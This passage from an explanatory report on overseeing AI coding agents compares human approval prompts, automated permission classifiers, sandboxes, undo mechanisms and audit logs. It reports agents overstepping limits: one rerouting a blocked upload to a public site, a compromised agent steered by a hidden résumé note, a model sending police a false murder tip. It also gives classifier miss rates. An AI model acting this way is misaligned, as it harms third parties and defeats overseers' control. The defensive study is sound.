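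That figure depends on which actions count as going too far. Many people would welcome the assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight, and only 12 percent of these participants refused to allow it. By contrast, 79 percent refused to let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

Players of a browser game did about as well, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. They had to approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure, and the game's author analyzed 409,000 of their decisions. Players missed 12 percent of obviously destructive commands but 35 percent of those that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of passwords. They did worst on an innocent-looking command that ran a script to send data to an outside server. They approved it 65 percent of the time, even though the script's contents appeared in the history just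 above the prompt. Players also often made the opposite mistake. For example, 45 percent refused a harmless command to clear out old build files.

In a third experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants completed realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé steered the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed that anything was wrong. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because participants were judging the agent's work rather than answering permission prompts.

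| Study | What people thought they were doing | Harmful share of requests | Harm stopped or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Taking part in a coding study | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Li and colleagues | Completing everyday tasks with an agent | Not applicable | 9% |
| Yan | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Looking for dangerous commands | About 34% | About 66% |

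The tasks differ in many ways, but people did far better when checking was their main job and harm was common. A developer at work is usually trying to finish a task, and nearly every prompt they see is harmless, so their catch rate is probably closer to the low figures.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Careful code review can still miss a harmful action, because a command that copies a password leaves no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may be because they used agents more, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues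 adjusted for usage.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed more than one answer, 48 percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, since interviews with 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that users can describe lapses in attention in general but may not recognize one while it is happening.

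### Asking less often and at better moments

If a person's attention is limited, asking them to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with two imaginary systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The person may end up approving everything the second system refers, even though it nominally offers more oversight.

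Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of when asking for approval less often would help. Suppose a session has 200 prompts and one dangerous command, which is equally likely to come at any point. If the person stops 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that, they have an 8 percent chance of stopping this one. If the software instead asks about only 40 actions and the person keeps up the 17 percent rate, the shorter list is safer when it has more than a 47 percent chance of including the dangerous command.

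But even a perfect list would give the person only a 17 percent chance of stopping it. Asking less often is not enough if people still can't tell what they are approving. In Yan's experiment, one group had a model approve the routine actions, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but kept all seven for actions that went too far. That group blocked 54 percent of those actions, no better than the 60 percent blocked by people who saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit in longer sessions.

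A third group in the same experiment wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81 percent of the time. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action. When overreach went through, it was nearly always because they had approved it when the assistant asked. Letting users write rules in advance helps little if most of the rules still require them to decide on each action.

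The point at which an agent asks for approval may matter as much as how often it asks. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, taken a poor approach or changed too much, and only a third mentioned risky commands. A person can correct many of the more common problems by reading the agent's plan. Approving the plan then covers a series of steps, much as one Medicare authorization covers a series of ambulance rides.

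In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints during a task. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that made mistakes while shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. In one version people checked only the final result, and in the other they also checked at a few points chosen to minimize the expected time. The checkpoints cut the total time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The checkpoints saved the most time, about 29 percent, when the agent made its mistake early, and added a little time when the mistake came late. The study measured time rather than harm, and it had no group that approved every step.

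Reviewing a plan can introduce errors, and it doesn't fully replace later checks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people often improved a poor plan but sometimes made a good one worse. Their involvement while the agent carried out the plan also improved accuracy in most tasks. A plan to "clean up old branches" would probably look fine to the user who asked for it. The user could see that some of the branches belong to colleagues only once the agent had listed the ones to delete.

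The evidence therefore supports asking the user to approve the plan, then asking again before the few steps that could do serious harm. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. The request should also be easy to judge. For example, it should list the 12 branches to be deleted and who created them, because a pattern that matches their names doesn't give the user anything to check. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the person and took little effort to verify.

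None of these studies compared how much harm occurs over a long session with this arrangement and with prompts at every step. It is also unclear how well people review actions when they see only a few prompts. They might take each one more seriously, or assume the software has already caught anything dangerous.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That could be good advice despite the 13.6 percent figure, because an engineer who has chosen to check ten commands is in a different frame of mind from a tester on their fiftieth prompt. It is unclear whether such an engineer would stop 15 percent of dangerous commands or 90 percent. An employer could find out with the method Anthropic's vendor used, by occasionally showing its engineers a fake dangerous command and counting how many refuse it.

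## Automated checks before an agent acts

People who click through dozens of permission prompts stop few dangerous commands, so Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second AI model answer most of these prompts. Anthropic has published the most detail about its version, Claude Code's auto mode. How well this kind of check works depends heavily on how clearly the user said what they wanted. It is more worthwhile when the agent can easily recover from a wrong block.

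### How auto mode decides

Auto mode's classifier mainly checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It skips most file reads, which cannot change anything, and most edits inside the folder, which the user can inspect later with version control. A user's allow rules let some commands skip the classifier, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every command starting with "python".

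The classifier works in two stages. First, a model reads the session and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. They removed the results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at recognizing actions that went too far. When the engineers also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked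 for.

A drawback of this design is that if an agent proposes to cancel a job called "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

Some of the classifier's rules are absolute, such as the ban on sending private code or secrets to outsiders. Others do not apply if the user has asked for the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, but "force-push this branch" does.

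An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent. The classifier reviews the assignment before the second agent starts, because otherwise the first agent's instructions would look like the user's own request and all of them would seem authorized.

### What a wrong block costs

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

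When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to make one extra attempt, and the user may never notice. If each wrong block ended the session instead, few people would use the feature, because wrong blocks are common over a long task. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of acceptable actions, a task with 200 checked actions has about a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block.

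After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user, then resumes once they approve the action. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and tell the agent to retry one. In March 2026, runs with no person available stopped at either limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the software blocks the action.

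Repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about which systems belong to the user's company. An administrator can resolve the most common mistakes by listing the company's code repositories and internal services as trusted.

### Anthropic's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage.

| | Acceptable actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
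|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the acceptable actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11 percent of the overreaching ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

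### When 98 percent of blocks are wrong

Suppose again that an agent takes a million actions and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The table applies Anthropic's error rates to them.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
| Acceptable actions blocked | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |

With both stages, about 98 percent of the blocked actions are acceptable. The classifier blocks only a small share of acceptable actions, but there are 9,999 acceptable actions for every harmful one.

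The gate can still be well worth having. If a wrong block costs $1 and a harmful action costs $5,000, the 4,000 wrong blocks cost $4,000, while the 83 correct blocks prevent $415,000 of harm. Before counting the cost of the checks, the gate saves money when a harmful action costs more than about 48 times as much as a wrong block.

The second stage prevents about 81,000 wrong blocks but lets through about 10 more harmful actions. That is worthwhile unless a harmful action is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a wrong block. A company might therefore prefer the stricter first stage for commands that could destroy its main database.

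In insurance claims, a precision of 2 percent would do great harm, because 98 percent of refusals would be wrong. In Medicare Advantage, inspectors found that 13 percent of refused authorizations were wrong. After a refusal, a provider has to gather records, appeal and wait, rather than finding another route within seconds, and the patient may go without care. If people appealed as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, about 3,500 of the 4,000 wrong refusals would go unchallenged.

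An insurer with these error rates would do much better looking for improper claims in general. If 6.55 percent of claims were improper, about 94 percent of its refusals would be right. An automatic gate is dangerous when it is used to find something very rare, such as an unusual kind of fraud, and each wrong refusal is expensive.

Low precision also makes the number of blocks a poor measure of a gate's value. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10 percent chance of a block even if the agent never attempted anything harmful.

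### A test with ambiguous instructions

The first independent test produced far worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 prompts for routine work on software systems, such as cleaning up old build files. Each prompt made the user's general aim clear but left open which items the agent should change, how far it should go or how risky the action was. The researchers judged 253 actions that changed something. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

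| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 harmful actions, or 81 percent, partly because 36.8 percent of all actions never reached the classifier. In those cases, the agent made the change by editing a file inside the project. For example, if the usual command was unavailable, an agent might edit the file that recorded the system's state. On the cleanup tasks, where this gap was widest, auto mode missed 92.9 percent of harmful actions.

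Sending those edits to the classifier would have helped only a little, because it could not distinguish harmful actions from acceptable ones on these tasks. It blocked 30 percent of the harmful actions it reviewed and 32 percent of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used different kinds of action. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on ordinary work, most of which is plainly harmless. Its 52 harmful cases were also conspicuous enough that someone had objected to them. Ji and colleagues chose cases near the boundary of what the user had authorized, where wrong blocks and wrong approvals are both more likely.

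The share of harmful actions that auto mode would miss for a given user depends on how many of them come from ambiguous requests, which neither study measured. If a fifth of them resembled the cases in the independent test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, auto mode would miss about 30 percent. If half resembled the independent test's cases, it would miss about 49 percent.

### Changes since March

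By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the software now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, because an upload that may be routine for a private repository is a leak if the repository is public.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the share that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks from a set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. This suggests the improvement went beyond the examples Apollo had shared. But the attacks were more malicious than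 anything Anthropic expects its agent to do unprompted, so 7 percent is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

Apollo did not repeat the ambiguous tasks, and neither did Anthropic in its study of human approval, so it is unclear how far the 81 percent figure has fallen. One current rule seems well suited to those tasks. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent did not create it in that session and the user did not name it. But most edits inside the project still skip the classifier, as they did in April.

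### Guessing what the user authorized

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as authorized by the user. It might have treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push, or approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. The engineers tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

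A larger study suggests why this is hard. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how agents respond to harmless requests that leave something out. The researchers took 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a test server, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they named its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, but the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of agent software and model worked through all 2,208 prompts with no gate in place.

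Depending on the combination, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27 to 46 percent of all runs. In many of the other runs they did not act, often because they stopped to ask a question. Among the runs in which they acted, 56 to 68 percent had one of these errors.

Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the failures. When the instruction gave the target's full name, 68 percent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. When it used the vaguest description, such as "the old one", that share fell to 9 percent, and 75 percent of actions affected the wrong target. Vague descriptions of the action caused fewer failures, because agents could often infer the action if they knew the target.

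The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the possible damage was small and 64 percent when it was large. An overseer therefore can't count on an agent to hold back before a risky step, at least with the older and mostly small models in this study.

An automated checker may also be unable to determine what the user meant. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" and three branches fit, the request does not specify which one. Auto mode's classifier may have even less information than the agent, because it does not receive the list of branches that the agent looked up. A more capable classifier could detect that the target is unclear, but only the user can say which branch to delete.

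The gate can still stop the action until the user names the target. In this study, blocking every action with the vaguest kind of target would have been right about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in three for actions with a fully named target. The study's instructions were written to be vague, so a gate would need testing on ordinary requests before anyone relied on these rates.

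Users cannot answer a question about every action, so a company may prefer to write down in advance what it allows. Including examples seems to help models apply these rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how well models could apply 28 rules to artificial tool calls, with and without examples of what each rule did and did not cover. The examples raised the catch rate for all 23 models compared, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points. For one model, the catch rate rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent, while the share of 252 acceptable actions that were wrongly interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 percent.

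Beno works for Agent Approve, a company with an interest in such gates, and the tool calls were artificial. The 4.8 percent rate is still 12 times the rate Anthropic reports on its employees' work, though the two sets of actions are too different for a close comparison. Beno's rules also state what is forbidden, which is easier to illustrate than what a particular user meant by "the old one".

### Commands that hide what they do

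Even if the user's wishes are clear, a classifier that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command will do, just as a person answering a prompt can. For example, "make clean" usually deletes leftover build files, but in some projects it might delete the source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that did the job but also deleted or overwrote an unrelated file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9 percent of the dangerous tasks and 3.9 percent of the safe versions.

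The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the product most people use. But a better model would face the same difficulty if it saw identical text for a dangerous task and its safe twin. A stricter model would mostly block more actions of both kinds. When the researchers gave another approver the full conversation but no information about effects, only 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the approver blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

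The researchers' own system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there without network access. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A model then reads a short report and decides whether to keep the result or restore the snapshot. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 1 percent of the matching safe tasks.

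The advantage was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, in which carrying out the request carelessly could leak a password, delete data or weaken security. About 14.8 percent of the tasks ended in harm with auto mode, and 10 percent when the researchers replaced its classifier with Caper. An agent with no gate caused harm in 19.7 percent, but it ran in different software, so it is uncertain how much auto mode itself reduced harm.

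Health insurers have no equivalent, since nobody can give a treatment provisionally and then decide whether to approve it. Caper can preview a change to a file, but it cannot send an email or a payment and then take it back. The researchers also did not test it against someone trying to evade it, for example with a program that behaves well while Caper is monitoring it.

### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In its usual setup, Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. It has to ask for permission to go beyond these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how a second agent answers these requests in place of the user.

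*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with an example based on use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

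| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Most reads, edits inside the project, commands the user's narrower rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
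| At the limit | The user answers prompts | The agent's turn ends |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of reviewed actions, 0.07% of all actions |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

We can't tell from the last two rows which gate is better. OpenAI tested its reviewer on artificial cases of overreach, which may be easier to recognize than real ones. It compared the reviewer's decisions with those of users, who might have approved some bad requests without reading them, so a few of the refusals could have been right. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 tool calls included actions that skip the classifier. Including them can lower the same gate's measured refusal rate more than tenfold, as OpenAI's two figures show.

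The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. Auto-review receives the results of earlier actions and can look things up, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could therefore detect that three branches matched a vague request, which auto mode's classifier usually could not. But it also reads more text that an outsider might have written.

A sandbox works even if no one recognizes the danger. If a project's build tool secretly tries to upload a password, the sandbox blocks the connection. But it does not protect the files that the agent is allowed to change, and the reviewer never sees a command that deletes them. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests would have happened inside its default sandbox.

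An outsider can sometimes deceive automated gates on purpose, and both companies warn users not to treat theirs as a guarantee.

### Delay and cost

Automated checks are usually much faster than a person, but their speed varies widely. Wu and colleagues measured several gates on their 682 tasks. The costs per check below are their cost per task divided by the number of checks.

| Gate | Median time per check | Model cost per check | Tasks that ended in harm |
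|---|---|---|---|
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | under 0.01 seconds | almost nothing | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (safety model) | 0.3 seconds | none, on the researchers' own hardware | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (safety model) | 0.6 seconds | $0.00015 | 18.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | not reported | at most $0.009 | 14.8% |
| Caper | 3.2 seconds | $0.0013 | 6.7% |

Caper's sandbox adds about half a second when it allows a command and 1.5 seconds when it blocks one. The fast gates did little to reduce harm, but speed alone does not explain that. Caper's approver took about as long to decide without the report on effects as with it. In Beno's test, the model with the 98.2 percent catch rate took 0.12 seconds and cost $0.00046 per check.

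The figure for auto mode is an upper limit because it ignores savings from reusing text the model has already processed. Those savings could be large, since the second stage reads nearly the same text as the first. According to Anthropic's documentation, most of the extra time and cost comes from shell commands and network requests, because most reads and edits skip the classifier. The documentation gives no measured times. In August, Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's tokens.

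A gate can cost more than the agent it checks. Caper's approver cost $0.0135 per task and the agent $0.0053, partly because the agent ran on a cheap model. Both costs are small compared with the cost of a person's time. If that time costs $60 an hour, waiting 3.7 seconds for Caper to check and allow a command costs about 6 cents, almost 50 times as much as the model's work on that check.

In the earlier comparison of a gate with an audit, the assumed cost of delay was half a cent per action, or about 0.3 seconds of someone's time. A delay costing 6 cents would not change the result in the large-loss case, where the expected harm is 50 cents per action. In the small-loss case, the expected harm is a fifth of a cent, so a wait of 0.12 seconds would cost as much as all the harm the gate could prevent.

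A delay of a few seconds per command matters only if someone is waiting, so it hardly affects the research agents that Nuro runs overnight. But if the gate wrongly blocks a necessary step, nobody is there to approve it, and the work may still be unfinished in the morning.

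## Actions that cannot be undone

Without checks before actions run, a mistaken block could not stall an agent working overnight, and a person could review its work in the morning. That is reasonable only if the person can still undo whatever went wrong. Undoing it depends on whether someone can restore the system to its earlier state, whether someone can withdraw the effect on other people, and whether anyone will notice the harm in time to do either.

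### From a file edit to a leak

The answers vary a great deal among things that agents commonly do.

| Action | Can someone restore the state? | Can someone withdraw the effect on others? | Will anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit under version control | Yes, if someone saved the earlier version | Usually | Usually |
| Database deletion, with a backup | Mostly | Partly | Only if it is before the backup expires |
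| Database deletion, no backup | No | No | There is no time |
| Payment | Sometimes, with a refund | Partly | Usually, at the next statement |
| Email to the wrong person | No | No | Perhaps, if the recipient replies |
| Leak of private data | No | Rarely | Often not |

Version control keeps every version of a file that someone has committed (saved to the project's history), and restoring one takes seconds. But it cannot recover an hour of uncommitted work that an agent overwrites. And if the agent edited a file in a billing program, restoring the file does not correct the bills sent in the meantime.

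Database deletions are harder to undo. Suppose a company backs up its customer records at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes them at 5 p.m. The backup restores everything except changes made in the last 15 hours. If the agent deleted only the addresses, and the company took orders for a week before anyone noticed, restoring the whole backup would erase a week of orders, so an engineer would have to extract the addresses from the backup and merge them with the newer records. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, since an account that can delete a database can sometimes delete its backups too. The delete command looks the same whether or not a usable backup exists.

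If an agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier will probably return the money. If it pays a fraudster, the money may be gone within an hour, just as some ambulance companies had nothing left when Medicare tried to recover its payments. Even a full refund can come too late for someone whose rent payment bounced because the account was empty.

A second email can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't do much after the first has disclosed everyone's salaries, because nobody can make the recipient forget them.

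A company can make a leaked password useless within minutes by replacing it, but it cannot replace a patient's leaked diagnosis. Deleting the exposed copy helps only if no other copies exist, which is nearly impossible to establish. Leaks are also easy to miss because the original file stays in place and everything keeps working.

### Preparing for a late discovery

An overseer can make some of these actions reversible before the agent starts. The simplest way is to arrange for snapshots, which are copies of the system's state from just before an action. Snapshots take up storage and time, so it makes sense to take one before each group of related actions instead of before every action. But restoring a snapshot to undo one bad action may then also undo several good ones.

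With staged changes, the agent does the work but someone else puts it into effect. The agent might draft an email without sending it, or edit a private copy of a website. Only the last step needs approval. The reviewer sees a finished result, which is usually easier to judge than a proposed command, and the agent can keep working on anything that does not depend on the reviewer's decision.

Delayed sending holds an agent's messages in an outbox for, say, 10 minutes, during which anyone can cancel them. This works only if someone checks the outbox in time. A person who reads it once, at the end of an eight-hour day, could catch mistakes only in messages from the last 10 minutes, about 2 percent of the day's total. An automated check could read every message within the 10 minutes. But if the check fails to run, the message still goes out, whereas an ordinary gate would hold it.

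A spending cap limits the size of the harm but doesn't prevent it. The cap has to cover the whole period between reviews, because losses under a daily cap add up. A cap of $200 a day allows a loss of $6,000 over a month without review, or $300,000 if a company runs 50 such agents.

Compensating actions, such as issuing a refund, sending a correction or replacing a password, offset harm without restoring the earlier state. They can fail or cause new harm, for instance if an agent refunds the wrong customer.

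### Act first, check afterward

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting agents act and validating the results afterward. They argue that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to read the code for it in advance. To make this safe, they propose providing a way to undo each action where possible and limiting the potential damage where it isn't. They built software, also called GoEX, to run agents' actions with these safeguards.

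GoEX tracks changes to files with the version control program Git. Git cannot track changes outside the folder it is set up in, so GoEX confines the agent to that folder. The full history of a large folder can take up a lot of space.

GoEX gives users two ways to undo an agent's changes to a database. It can make the changes as a transaction, a group of changes that the database accepts or discards together, and hold the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep them. This guarantees a clean undo, but it is slower, and other people may have to wait for the user's decision. GoEX can instead make the change immediately and have a language model write a second command that reverses it. Nobody has to wait, but the model may get the reversal wrong, so GoEX first tries both commands on a small imitation of the database and shows the user the outcome. This test can miss a problem if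 the imitation leaves out a relevant feature of the real database, such as a link that deletes a customer's orders along with the customer.

For online services such as the messaging program Slack, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals. When an action has no entry, a model proposes a reversal, and GoEX records whether it worked so that the model can be "wrong at most once". Patil and colleagues point out that deleting a Slack message is not necessarily the reverse of sending one, because the delete command may take the number of messages to remove. With the wrong number, the undo would delete messages that had nothing to do with the agent, so even one mistake may be too many. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

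An email cannot be reliably unsent, so GoEX limits the agent's access instead. A user can let an agent read email without letting it send any. GoEX also searches the user's request for the names of services and unlocks only those it finds, so a request to send a Slack message does not give the agent access to the user's bank. Such a simple search would presumably unlock the bank even if the user mentioned it only to tell the agent to leave it alone.

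The paper's running example shows where this approach stops working. A user asks an assistant to send an important email to their boss, but it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Nobody can unsend the email, and limiting the assistant's access would not have helped, because it needed permission to send email to do its job. Checking the recipient before sending would have helped, as would a delay long enough for the user to notice the mistake.

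Patil and colleagues accept that checking afterward is not always better. They write that tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but that checking the process may be preferable for an audit report. They also suggest that online services offer dry runs, which preview an action's result before the user approves it.

The GoEX paper did not measure how often undo worked or how much it slowed an agent. Caper's sandbox shows that undoing file changes need not take long, but it cannot take back a payment or an email either.

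An operator can measure how often undo works on their own system by running a few hundred of the agent's past actions on a copy, undoing each one, and comparing the copy with its starting state. They need this figure before relying on review afterward. The test would also expose backups that nobody had ever tried to restore.

### When the log doesn't settle who was right

Undoing actions is useful only if the reviewer can tell which ones to undo. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) argues that ordinary logs often don't contain enough information for this, because they record what an agent did but not the rules and circumstances at the time.

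Suppose an agent gave a customer a $400 refund in March, and an auditor finds it in June, when the limit for refunds is $300. The auditor needs to know the limit in March, whether the customer's account had a fraud warning at the time of the refund, and whether any check approved it. If the log entry contains only the refund, the auditor can't determine whether the agent was at fault.

Fatmi proposes a software gate that every action must pass through. The gate first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that requests with the same meaning look the same. It then uses the current policy to decide whether to allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. The tool that would carry out the action accepts it only with a signed approval for that exact action. The gate records each decision with the policy version and a digest, a short code calculated from the system's state.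 Each record also includes a code calculated from the previous record, so if someone altered an old record, it would no longer match the code in the next one.

An auditor can rerun the decision with the same policy and state and should get the same answer. They can also rerun it with a stricter policy to see what that policy would have stopped. Rerunning a decision requires a saved copy of the state, because the digest can confirm that a copy is the right one but can't be used to rebuild the data.

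The argument holds for ordinary logs, but it is weaker as an argument against auditing, because an overseer could run the same software without letting it block anything and keep the records. The auditor would then know how the policy applied to each action at the time, and the agent would never have to wait. The overseer would lose the power to stop an action before it runs, which matters little for the $400 refund, since the company can probably recover the money, but a great deal for a deleted database.

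Even a perfect record of this kind covers only whether the policy allowed an action. Fatmi deliberately leaves out whether the user wanted the action. If the policy let an agent delete branches on the shared server, the record would show that the deletion was authorized, although the user who asked it to "clean up old branches" may have meant only their own. The auditor would also need the conversation to determine what the user meant.

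Checks against fixed rules are fast. In a test by Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds and 95 percent took less than 10, using artificial requests on a single desktop-class machine. None of the 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without approval succeeded. However, the paper also reports that only 99.93 percent of executions had a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test, but a gate that no action can bypass should handle those too.

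### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which offered information about someone "matching the description" seen in the area, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

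The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the police.

Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions two days later, and described their impact as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

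Both positions are reasonable. The harm was small because the website's spam filter kept the tip from wasting any investigator's time, but Anthropic did not control that filter and could not have counted on it. If the tip had reached a detective, 81 days would have been long enough to interview people on the street named in the tip. Nobody could have given those people their time back or removed a suspicion that had fallen on one of them.

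The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the action and the time it took to tell the police. An overseer should track these separately because they have different remedies. Reviewing logs more often shortens the time to find a problem, but reporting it quickly depends on having someone whose job is to call the people affected.

Waiting for complaints would not have worked here, though it can be far cheaper than a random audit. The police did not know they had received a false tip, let alone that a machine had written it, because the message was in their spam folder.

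The detection lag also determines how much a backup is worth. Suppose a company keeps backups for W days, and the chance of discovering a wrong deletion is the same every day, with an average lag of T days. The share of deletions that someone discovers while the backup still exists is:

1 − e^(−W/T)

| Average detection lag | Share discovered within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 1 day | nearly 100% |
| 10 days | 95% |
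| 30 days | 63% |
| 81 days | 31% |

The recoverable share in the cost formula therefore falls as the lag grows. To discover 95 percent of wrong deletions in time, a company has to keep its backups for about three times the average lag, or roughly eight months if the lag averages 81 days. Most companies would probably find it easier to review the logs sooner than to keep backups that long.

After the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. This restriction is very broad, and it hinders tests that need real websites. But Anthropic could not undo what its models did on other people's websites, and it had been slow to find out.

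### Stopping an agent that is already running

An overseer can also watch an agent as it works and interrupt it after a harmful action, rather than checking actions before they run or auditing them afterward. The interruption comes too late to prevent that action, but it prevents the harmful ones that would have followed.

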